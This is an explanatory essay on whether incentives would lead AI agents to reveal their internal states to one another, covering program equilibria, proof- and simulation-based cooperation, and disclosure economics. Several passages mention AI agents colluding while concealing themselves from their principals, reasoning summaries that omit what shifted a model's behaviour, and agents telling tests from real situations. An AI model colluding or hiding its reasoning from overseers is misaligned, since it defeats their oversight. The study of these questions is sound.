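# Whether economic incentives would lead artificial agents to make their internal states transparent to one another

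## What it means for one agent to see inside another

An artificial agent is a program that acts for a person or firm, its principal, and chooses at least some of its own steps. Many agents now run on large language models, and companies have begun to let them bargain with one another. Such an agent's behavior depends on its code, its model's stored numbers and its written instructions. Another party could in principle read all of these before dealing with the agent, but could not do the same with a human negotiator. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, gives this difference as a reason to model interactions between AI agents as games between programs that read each other's source code. However, someone has to permit the reading, and it is not obvious that a self-interested agent would.

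Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and Microsoft have already had two AI agents negotiate a trade in US Treasury securities. According to The Business Times, in *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, Microsoft's treasury department gave its agent a description of a satisfactory transaction, the two agents haggled and agreed on a price, and humans then approved it. If BNY's agent could have learned the worst price that Microsoft's agent would accept, it could have held out for exactly that price. Microsoft's agent could have done the same with BNY's, so each side had a reason to pay to see inside the other's agent. Each also had a reason to find out whether the other would deliver what it agreed to. Besides human approval, this trade had a control layer at BNY that let both sides confirm that they understood the terms the same way. Agents that deal without such a layer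 would need some other basis for trust.

An agent's internal state is whatever inside it determines what it will do. Transparency is the degree to which another agent can learn that state. Inspection is any act of learning it, including simulation, which means running a copy of the agent to see what it does.

### Two games

An agent that knows the other side's price limit benefits at the other side's expense, but both can benefit when it knows that the other side will keep its word. Game theorists study that possibility mostly through two small games. They look for each game's Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium may still be a bad outcome for everyone.

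The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes it with two arrested bank robbers. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

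| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, and neither can do better by changing only its own move.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a version that software could plausibly face. Two charitable funds, each managed by an AI, have $10,000 each left to give. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units, because it benefits from the other's donation too. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one cleans streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. Each fund does better by cleaning streets whatever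 the other does, so both clean streets.

In the trust game, only one player has to take a risk. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble, which offers an AI assistant to manage them. If the AI manages the savings honestly, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could also have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take everything. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

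| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once Alice trusts Bobble, Bobble prefers the 150 from stealing to the 25 from cooperating. Alice can work this out, and trusting is a losing bet for her if the chance of theft is above one in five. So she walks out, and no profit is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this structure to David Hume's example of two farmers, who both lose their harvest because the one who would have to help first does not expect the other to return the help.

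Bobble lacks a commitment, which would bind its future action in a way Alice can see and rely on. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, gives the textbook example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel. If Bobble could just as visibly bind its AI to cooperate, Alice would trust it and Bobble would earn 25 instead of nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment to cooperate is useless or worse, because the other player still prefers 5 to 3 and will defect, leaving the committed player with 0. A player there has to commit to cooperating if and only if the other side verifiably does too. Programs that read each other can make such conditional commitments, and game theorists call a Nash equilibrium between these programs a program equilibrium.

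Letting others see an intention is weaker than committing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if the player would benefit from ignoring it. One answer, which it takes from the philosopher Peter Danielson, is to treat the strategy as an algorithm that defines the player, leaving the player no later chance to reconsider. Software can come close to this, which people can rarely, if ever, do.

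### What an agent could show

An agent that shows its internal state can reveal all of it or just one number. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) covers this range in a single model. Under full transparency, each program receives the other's exact program. Under partial transparency, it receives only a set of probabilities over the programs the other might be running. Under no transparency, it receives the same probabilities whatever program the other submits.

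Their model also gives a good test for anything an agent might show, which is whether it would have looked different if the agent had meant to defect. On this account, that matters more than how much the agent shows. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibria without randomised choices then have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game, even though some information has passed between the players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players still defect.

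The source code of a short conventional program can show exactly what the program will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study agents that search for mathematical proofs about what another agent's code will do. The simplest of their agents ignores its opponent and always cooperates, which any reader can see from its one line of instructions. A neural network's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are much harder to read. Leskelä points out that researchers have the full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but still mostly do not understand how it works. A reader who cannot interpret a network's weights can still run the network and observe what it does.

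Even that leaves gaps. A language-model agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt and the software around the model, which is presumably why *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for what agents should disclose to their users, puts source code and system prompts in the same tier. Randomness is another gap. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, imagine a robot that plays rock, paper, scissors by an internal random draw. A reader who knows the robot's odds but cannot predict the draw learns only that each move has a one in three chance, which is no help. Leskelä also notes that an agent could have changed something in its surroundings before it opened itself up, and reading the agent would not reveal the change.

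Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while it handles a particular input. They are closer to the decision at hand than the weights are, and another agent might search them for signs of a plan to cheat. But they describe only one run, while a copy of the weights lets the other agent test as many situations as its computing power allows. Activations also need interpreting, and Leskelä seems right to caution that being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not directly make them verifiable in a specific negotiation, especially when the two sides are hostile or unequal in ability.

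Written reasoning, the text that many language models produce before they act, is easy to read and can contain things that an agent's messages leave out. *Trilemma* (2026) describes agents that act for two colleagues, Alice and Carol, neither of whom wants to be paired with a third, Bob. In one run, Carol's agent spends most of its reasoning on how much it may say without giving away what Carol has told her friends. It settles on "it's the pairing, not the ticket", acknowledging a constraint without naming it. Alice's agent sees only that phrase. If it could read the reasoning, it would learn that Carol's agent is protecting a confidence.

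However, the reasoning text may not mention what influenced the agent's behaviour. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports experiments that varied, among other things, whom a model was dealing with, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the factor that had shifted its behaviour. How much of the shift appeared in the text differed between models and between behaviours. Less of it appeared for closed models, whose providers return only a summary of the reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries understated several shifts or left them out almost entirely. A reader relying on those summaries would have missed real changes in behaviour, the kind of failure that the test of Duclaux and colleagues identifies.

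An agent can state a policy about what it will or won't do without revealing how it decides. An agent that means to cheat can state the same policy, so the policy is more informative when someone else enforces it. *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, published by The Paypers, describes Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, which lets a business define what its agent may buy and how much it may spend, and enforces those limits at the point of payment. A merchant can then rely on the limits, but doesn't learn what the agent intends within them.

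A single score for how similar two agents are is the least revealing item on the list. From it, an agent can infer only that the other will probably act as it does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave such scores to nine language models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of cases at a score of 80 percent, then dropped back to none as the score rose.

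Some of this disagreement arises because the score leaves out information the reader needs to choose a move. Even if it is taken as the probability that the other agent makes the same move as the reader, it doesn't specify what an agent that does not match will do. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If an agent that does not match defects regardless of the reader's move, cooperating has an expected payoff of three times the score and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better when the score is above one third. If it does the opposite of the reader instead, the threshold rises to five sevenths, or about 71 percent. Kundu and colleagues found models that made the first assumption and, less often, models that made the second. Other models rejected the calculation on the ground that one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Philosophers call this position causal decision theory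 and have not agreed on whether it is right. The Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that were random noise, which is more worrying for anyone who would build on such scores.

### Transparency that the setting imposes and transparency that an agent chooses

Nearly all the formal work on these games leaves out the agents' decision whether to become transparent to one another. Duclaux and colleagues remark that the literature treats transparency as a given feature of the environment, and they instead have an outside designer decide what each program may observe. Capraro and Halpern (2016) study "translucent" players, who may give away a change of plan as a person gives away guilt, and who do not choose to be translucent. Conitzer and Oesterheld's charitable funds run on open code because donors may demand it or outsiders may find bugs in it, reasons unrelated to the other fund.

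Models of simulation generally don't explain why an agent would make itself easier to simulate. In the 2023 story, Bobble shares part of its AI's source code because it wants Alice's business, but the mathematics starts once Alice can already simulate the AI. The 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues assumes that neither player controls the cost of simulation, though it adds that a robot's owner might in practice obfuscate its design, make it easier to understand or even subsidise the reader. An account of incentives would have to explain those choices. An earlier equilibrium concept from Ehud Kalai and his co-authors is an exception because, as Critch and colleagues point out, it lets designers choose whether their agents are open-source.

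A theorem that both players do better under transparency does not show that either would choose it, which needs a separate argument. The theorem compares outcomes with and without transparency, but each agent can decide only whether to reveal its own internal states. It may not know whether the other will do the same, and it may have something to hide.

### The agent and its principal

It also matters who chooses the agent, which in the formal models is usually the principal. Critch and colleagues distinguish the game the agents play from the higher-level game their designers play in picking which agent to send. Conitzer and Oesterheld admit that this perspective does not address how the agent itself should reason. In the 2024 model, Alice can simulate the robot but not Bob, who chose it, so even a perfect reading of the robot does not let her see inside Bob, whose interests are at stake.

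Commercial practice is similar. Google's specification for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents exchange tasks and messages, lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the other side gets a task number, the states the task passes through and a card describing the agent, but not the agent's model, memory, tools or plan. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* cites data privacy and intellectual property as the reasons. Both are the owner's concerns, and an agent selling a bond may have no stake of its own in whether a competitor copies its weights.

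Still, agents already control some disclosure, at least in what they write to others. Carol's agent in *Trilemma*, for example, decided for itself how much of her confidence to give away. An agent's interests can also conflict with those of the people it works for. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in their experiments as a model of collusion, in which AI agents that are supposed to check each other pursue their own preferences instead. Such agents might want to be readable to each other but not to the people they work for.

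Whether incentives lead to transparency therefore depends on three questions, and the evidence for each is of a different kind. Does an agent gain more from the trust it wins by being read than it loses by being read? How does the answer change with the resources that reading takes, since a reader may skip an inspection that takes too many, and an agent that expects not to be read may act differently? Would the strongest agents agree to be read, when they may have the most to hide and the least need for anyone's trust?

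## What an agent gains when others can read its decision procedure

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player's choice affects the other's, so both defect and get 1 each. Now suppose each player submits a program to choose for it, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing. If a player replaces a cooperative program with one that defects, the other program reads different code and may respond differently. Any gain from being readable in this game comes from that response.

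### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The simplest cooperative program equilibrium comes from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. His program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces the idea to the 1980s, when J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described an equivalent program. Tennenholtz noted that a pair of CliqueBots is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players submit programs.

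CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison. It can produce that text from a template and an instruction to fill in the template with the template itself, a trick programmers call quining. It can't contain a full quotation of itself, because that quotation would have to contain another one, and so on.

Suppose that both players hand in CliqueBot, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from before.

1. Each program finds that the texts match and cooperates, so each player gets 3.
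2. One player considers switching to a program that always defects, hoping for 5. The texts no longer match, so the other player's CliqueBot defects too, and the switch earns 1.
3. Any other replacement also has a different text, so it also meets defection. Against a defector, the most that any program can earn is 1.

Switching programs therefore lowers a player's payoff from 3 to at most 1. To get 5, the player would have to change its program's move without changing the program's text, which is impossible when the other player reads the whole text and the text determines the move.

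The same method can support bargains that are much worse for one side. Suppose that under the agreed text, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates only half the time. The first player averages 1.5 and the second averages 4. Either would get at most 1 by submitting any other program, so this is also a program equilibrium. A pair of programs that always defect is one too, since neither responds to what it reads. A readable agent could therefore gain 2, 0.5 or nothing over the 1 it gets without any reading, depending on which programs the players expect from each other.

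CliqueBot is also very fragile. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Two firms' agents that run on different models would never match, even if both were willing to cooperate. A list of acceptable partners would help somewhat, but someone would have to work out in advance who belongs on it.

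### A program that cooperates on proof

Barasz and colleagues replace the test of the other program's text with a test of its behaviour. Their program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues study a version that stops after checking every proof up to a fixed length, which they call DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Below, "FairBot" refers to both versions.

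FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator because it can prove from one line of text that the program will cooperate. It defects against an unconditional defector because no valid proof exists that the defector will cooperate. Against another FairBot, the search for a proof looks circular, because each program cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After some five minutes of discussion, around 95 percent guessed that the search would end without a proof and the programs would defect.

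They cooperate if the length limit is large enough. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can prove statements about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The notation □X means "there is a proof of X". By Löb's theorem, if such a system can prove "□X implies X", then it can prove X.

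Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If X is provable, each program's search will find a proof that the other cooperates, and each will then cooperate. So □X ("X is provable") implies X. The proof system can prove this implication from the two programs' source code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The theorem may still look like a trick. Its proof uses a self-referential sentence, Ψ: "If there is a proof of this sentence, both programs cooperate."

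1. Suppose that there is a proof of Ψ.
2. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Combining this with Ψ, it can prove that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both find it and cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if there is a proof of Ψ, both programs cooperate. That is the content of Ψ, so these steps amount to a proof of Ψ.
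5. Since Ψ now has a proof, both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to reason endlessly about the other's reasoning about it. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could use a similar argument. Two companies would inspect each other's policies and then both sign a prediction that they will cooperate. The prediction is self-fulfilling if each company's policy is to cooperate once it knows that the other will.

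FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. This also makes two FairBots an equilibrium, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows by checking that they cooperate with each other and that neither player gains by switching programs. A player who switches gets at most 3 if the new program cooperates with FairBot, and gets 1 if it defects, because FairBot then can't prove it will cooperate and defects too.

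Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use a different proof system. The argument also works for programs that act partly at random. Critch and colleagues consider programs that cooperate with probability q after proving that the other will cooperate with probability at least q. When two such programs play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80 percent if q is 90 percent.

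The main practical difficulty is searching for a proof. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, would be enough for a rigorous proof that an unconditional defector defects. *Math for AI safety* lists as an open problem how long a proof two FairBots need before they cooperate. Going through possible proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with proof length. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs could try the right proof first and finish in a fraction of a second, and they conjecture that a suitable version could run on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the theory in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, using about 159,000 lines of code. But they worked out what the programs would do by proving theorems about them, because running the searches would be impractical.

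Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They answered "no, not yet", because the computations may be intractable and because the results assume that agents can exchange their source code with perfect reliability.

They also built a less generous program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot therefore gets 5 against an unconditional cooperator, which gets 0. Being easy to read helps an agent against PrudentBot only if the agent would also punish defection, and such an agent may have trouble proving that it would. PrudentBot, for example, punishes a defector because it searches for a proof that the defector will cooperate and finds none, but proving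 that this search fails can take a longer proof than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues find that whether two PrudentBots with the same limit on proof length cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

### A program that cooperates after simulation

Instead of looking for a proof, a program could run the other program and copy its move. If both do this, each starts a copy of the other, which starts a copy of the first, and neither ever moves. The program in Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 paper on robust program equilibrium avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the resulting move.

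When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 1 percent, the chain contains 100 programs on average. The last one cooperates without simulating its opponent, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated. Both programs therefore always cooperate, without proving anything about each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that a broader family of such programs also halts with probability 1.

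A player who switches to a program that always defects gets 5 when the other program cooperates without looking, and 1 otherwise. The average is 1 + 4ε, or 1.04 if ε is 1 percent, far less than the 3 from cooperating. With these payoffs, no replacement program does better than cooperating as long as ε is at most one third, even if it chooses its moves at random. But Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates against a defector and gets 0, so it isn't completely protected as FairBot is.

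Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues disagree, saying that a well-designed search can start with the hypotheses that would break the circle. Unlike proof search, simulation works on programs nobody can reason about mathematically, including neural networks.

Programs that look for proofs can also cooperate with programs that simulate their opponents, as Oesterheld discusses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). FairBot can tell from the simulating program's text that the program will cooperate if FairBot does. A proof that FairBot cooperates would therefore also prove that its opponent cooperates, which is the proof FairBot is looking for, so Löb's theorem applies as before. Agents thus don't have to settle on one method of reading each other. People don't have to write the programs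 either, since *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that language models can write code that analyses an opponent's code and adapts to it.

### Seeing only part of the other program

All of these programs receive the complete text of the other player's program. Under partial transparency, as Duclaux and colleagues define it, a program receives only a belief, which gives the probability of each program the other player might be using.

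There is a short proof of their theorem that such beliefs make no difference when players can change their behaviour undetectably. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but the first player has a different move that would give it a higher payoff against the second player's current move. If undetectable changes are always possible, some other program makes the better move and gives the second player's program the same belief. The second player's move then stays the same, so the first player gains by switching programs, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Each player's move must therefore be its best reply to the other's, as in the game without any reading.

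If a reader can test a program only from the outside, by seeing how it behaves on certain inputs, the program's owner can change what it does on every other input. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter bad behaviour only if the agent can't distinguish them from real situations.

Their experiments examine what happens between no transparency and full transparency. They use eight programs, including FairBot, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and several that simulate the opponent against simpler programs. The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The experiments vary two things:

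- The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes. It runs from 0, where the signal reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the program. Telling eight programs apart takes three bits of information, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.
- The caution level is the probability that a program requires before it cooperates. At 80 percent, it cooperates only if its belief gives at least that much weight to programs with which it would cooperate.

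The researchers also compared two kinds of signal. Programs are hard to tell apart under a behavioural signal if they make similar moves, and under a syntactic signal if they have similar code. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. The table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

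| Caution level | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 80 percent, every equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

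If real agents behaved like this, becoming slightly more transparent would often bring them no benefit. At a caution level of 80 percent, two agents that raised their transparency from 0.10 to 0.40 would still defect. An agent that can become transparent only gradually would have to accept the disadvantages of transparency for some time before it benefited.

The exact numbers are tentative because the researchers chose the eight programs and the results assume an answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but at higher caution levels cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency and then disappears as transparency increases, so there is no single threshold. Both players always have the same transparency level, so the experiments don't show what happens when only one agent becomes more transparent.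 Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every transparency level, including the highest.

### A single number for similarity

Agents could reveal even less than this and still cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study players who see only one number, which measures how different their two policies are. A policy consists of a threshold and two instructions, such as to cooperate if the difference is at or below the threshold and to defect otherwise. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the measure, it is rational to be more cooperative towards a similar opponent. It also gives conditions under which players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate only when the difference is small.

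A simple calculation shows how accurate the measure has to be. Suppose two players have the same policy and cooperate for 3 each. If one switches to defecting, the measure shows a large difference with probability d, and the other player then defects too. The player who switches earns 5 if the switch goes unnoticed and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 5 − 4d, which is less than 3 if d is above 50 percent. False alarms raise this threshold because they make players with the same policy defect against each other. If both players see the same measurement and it gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time, d has to be above 55 percent. A measure that never reacts to the switch gives no protection, in line with the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues.

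Kundu and colleagues, whose experiments gave language models similarity scores, propose a different theory. An agent considering a change of strategy treats its own change as evidence that similar agents will change in the same way. With zero similarity, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibria. Exact copies have to play whichever shared strategy is best for all of them, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate. If similarity is the chance that the other agent matches a switch to defection rather than continuing to cooperate, the similarity required for cooperation is again one half.

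The two theories require different things of an agent, however. In Oesterheld et al.'s model, switching policies changes the number that the other player sees, which changes what that player does. A purely selfish agent that cares only about the effects of its choices therefore has reason not to switch. In Kundu et al.'s theory, such an agent would still defect, because switching has no effect on the other agent. An agent that wants to gain others' trust by revealing a similarity score would do better to use one that depends on the policy it will actually follow.

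### When openness is a choice

In all of this work, the programs can already read each other, at least in part. In the following example, which is the author's own, being readable is a choice.

Two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before playing, each decides whether to open its program to the other, without knowing the other's decision. Opening lowers an agent's payoff by k, which covers everything it gives up, from computing time to secrets. Open agents run a program like FairBot, so they cooperate with each other but defect against closed agents, about which they can prove nothing. Closed agents defect because cooperating would not earn them more. The row agent's payoff comes first.

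| | Other opens | Other stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 3 − k, 3 − k | 1 − k, 1 |
| **Stay closed** | 1, 1 − k | 1, 1 |

Let q be the probability that the other agent opens. Opening then earns 3q + 1(1 − q) − k on average, or 1 + 2q − k, while staying closed earns 1. Opening is therefore better only if q is greater than k/2. If k is 0.5, an agent should open when it thinks the other is more than 25 percent likely to do so. If k is 1.5, the threshold is 75 percent. If k is 2 or more, the agent should never open.

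If each agent expects the other to stay closed, q is zero, and an agent that opens alone loses k and gains nothing. Both staying closed is therefore an equilibrium for any k above zero. Both opening is also an equilibrium if k is at most 2, and it is better for both agents if k is less than 2. For example, if k is 0.1, two agents could each miss a gain of 1.9 because neither expects the other to open.

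This depends on the agents deciding at the same time. Suppose instead that one agent can open first, and the other sees this and can still open before they play. The second agent can now get 3 − k by opening or 1 by staying closed, so it opens if k is less than 2. The first agent can predict this, so it has good reason to open. A visible and lasting decision to open would solve much of the problem, provided the first agent is right about the second agent's costs.

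The example suggests that two agents can understand each other perfectly well and still correctly predict that both will stay closed. They need some way to change those expectations as well as a way to read each other. This is one answer to an argument by Critch and colleagues that might seem to make openness likely in any case. They argue that agents that reach a Nash equilibrium in a single encounter must already know something about each other, since each has to know what the other will do, and they ask why the agents wouldn't use that understanding to reveal commitments and get a better result.

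The trust game is easier in this respect because only Bobble has to open its AI. Doing so can win Alice's trust, which earns Bobble $25,000 minus the cost of opening. Bobble doesn't need to see inside Alice or expect her to open anything, but she does need to find its AI worth inspecting.

### Whether readable programs make others readable

Critch and colleagues claim that programs like FairBot give other agents an incentive to be legible, meaning that others can easily verify what they will do. If so, a few open agents might lead many others to become open too. One way to test the claim is to compare FairBot with its mirror image, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. The table shows what different programs earn against each.

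| The other program | Earns against FairBot | Earns against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, with a proof in reach | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates, with no proof in reach | 0 | 3 |
| Defects, with a proof in reach | 1 | 1 |
| Defects, with no proof in reach | 1 | 5 |

The claim is right about FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. A program that cooperates with FairBot gets 3 if FairBot can verify this and 0 if its code is too tangled to analyse. A program that would otherwise defect can gain 2 by becoming a verifiable cooperator. But CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect, so the highest payoff against it goes to a program that defects and hides the fact. The incentive to be legible thus exists because FairBot requires proof of cooperation, and a population of programs like CUPOD would encourage concealment.

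CUPODs don't even cooperate with each other. By the same use of Löb's theorem, two CUPODs with a large enough length limit find a proof that both will defect, so both defect. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, and Duclaux and colleagues have now settled it for the proof system they use. FairBot and CUPOD are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped. In that system, swapping the two moves throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and gets 5, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

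Critch and colleagues also claim that FairBot rewards programs for rewarding legibility in others. FairBot does cooperate with such programs, but it also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which reward everyone, and both kinds of program get a payoff of 3. FairBot alone therefore gives an agent a reason to be readable, but no reason to go to the trouble of reading others.

All these incentives also depend on how often an agent meets a FairBot. If a share s of the population consists of open FairBots and the rest are closed defectors, an agent that becomes an open FairBot earns 1 + 2s − k on average. It gains only if s is greater than k/2, the same condition as in the two-agent example. Critch and colleagues leave open the question of when a population containing FairBots would evolve into one where everyone rewards legible cooperation.

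Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues with full transparency provide some evidence. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of their eight programs. All 1,000 reached full cooperation, and FairBot survived in all of them. In 955, unconditional cooperators also survived, along with a program that cooperates with any program that cooperates with unconditional cooperators. However, every program was readable at no cost, and FairBot made up an eighth of the starting population on average. Neither condition would hold for the first agent to make itself readable in a population of unreadable ones.

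A variation on the experiment comes closer to that situation. It added two programs, one that defects only against FairBot and one that defects only against CUPOD. Of the 1,000 populations, 975 reached full cooperation and 23 were still at full defection at the end of the longest simulations. In those 23, FairBot had become rare and gained only when it met another FairBot, so it spread extremely slowly. Mutual cooperation pays 2 more than mutual defection here too, so if the cost of opening had been more than twice FairBot's share of the population, FairBot would have earned less than the defectors and died out.

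## Why silence counts against an agent with something good to show

When two agents decide at the same time whether to open their programs, an agent that opens alone ends up worse off. An agent that sells a service may be better placed, because its clients want to know how reliable it is. If it can prove that it is reliable, it gains by doing so even when every other agent stays closed. Clients will then start to wonder why the other agents haven't offered proof.

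In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* considers a salesman who may conceal data about his product but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer assumes that the missing data is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Economists call the chain of inferences behind this result unravelling.

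### From the average to the worst

Suppose an agent's reliability is the probability that it completes a job, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally common. A client pays each agent an amount equal to the reliability it expects from that agent. Each agent knows its own reliability and can either prove it exactly, at no cost, or stay silent.

1. If all agents stay silent, the client expects 0.5 from each and pays 0.5. An agent with a reliability of 0.8 can get 0.8 by proving it, so it does, and so does every other agent above 0.5.
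2. The silent agents now all lie between 0 and 0.5, so the client pays them 0.25. Those above 0.25 gain by disclosing.
3. The payment for silence falls to 0.125, more agents disclose, and the payment halves again. After ten rounds, only agents below about 0.001 are still silent.

The process stops only at the agent that never completes a job, which gets 0 either way. The rounds only make the reasoning easier to follow, and agents and clients who think it through would reach the end at once.

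Half of the agents would have preferred a world without proofs. An agent with a reliability of 0.3, for example, got 0.5 when everyone was silent and now gets 0.3. It discloses because it would get even less by staying silent.

A reader that assumes the worst can also give an agent a reason to reveal its next move. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a small game in which player A goes left or right and player B then moves. A judges each direction by the lowest payoff A could get from it, so A goes right and B gets 2. If B truthfully commits in advance to the move it would make on the left, A goes left and B gets 3.

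### When disclosure costs something

Producing a proof may take an auditor's fee or a lot of computing time. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 showed that unravelling then stops partway, and those with the least to show stay silent.

Let c be the cost of disclosing, and suppose that agents below some reliability t stay silent. Their average reliability is t/2, so the client pays each of them t/2. An agent at exactly t gets t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent, so it is indifferent when t = 2c. If c is 0.1, the lowest fifth of agents stay silent and get 0.1 each. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

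With c at 0.1, four fifths of agents spend 0.1 each on a proof, so the average income across all agents falls from 0.5 to 0.42. Only agents above 0.6 do better than they would if nobody could prove anything. An agent at 0.4 still buys a proof, because it keeps 0.3 after paying and would get only 0.1 by staying silent. The spending is a pure loss unless clients use the information, for example by giving the hardest jobs to the most reliable agents.

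The agent that discloses bears this cost. The client's cost of checking affects how honestly agents behave and needs a different analysis.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

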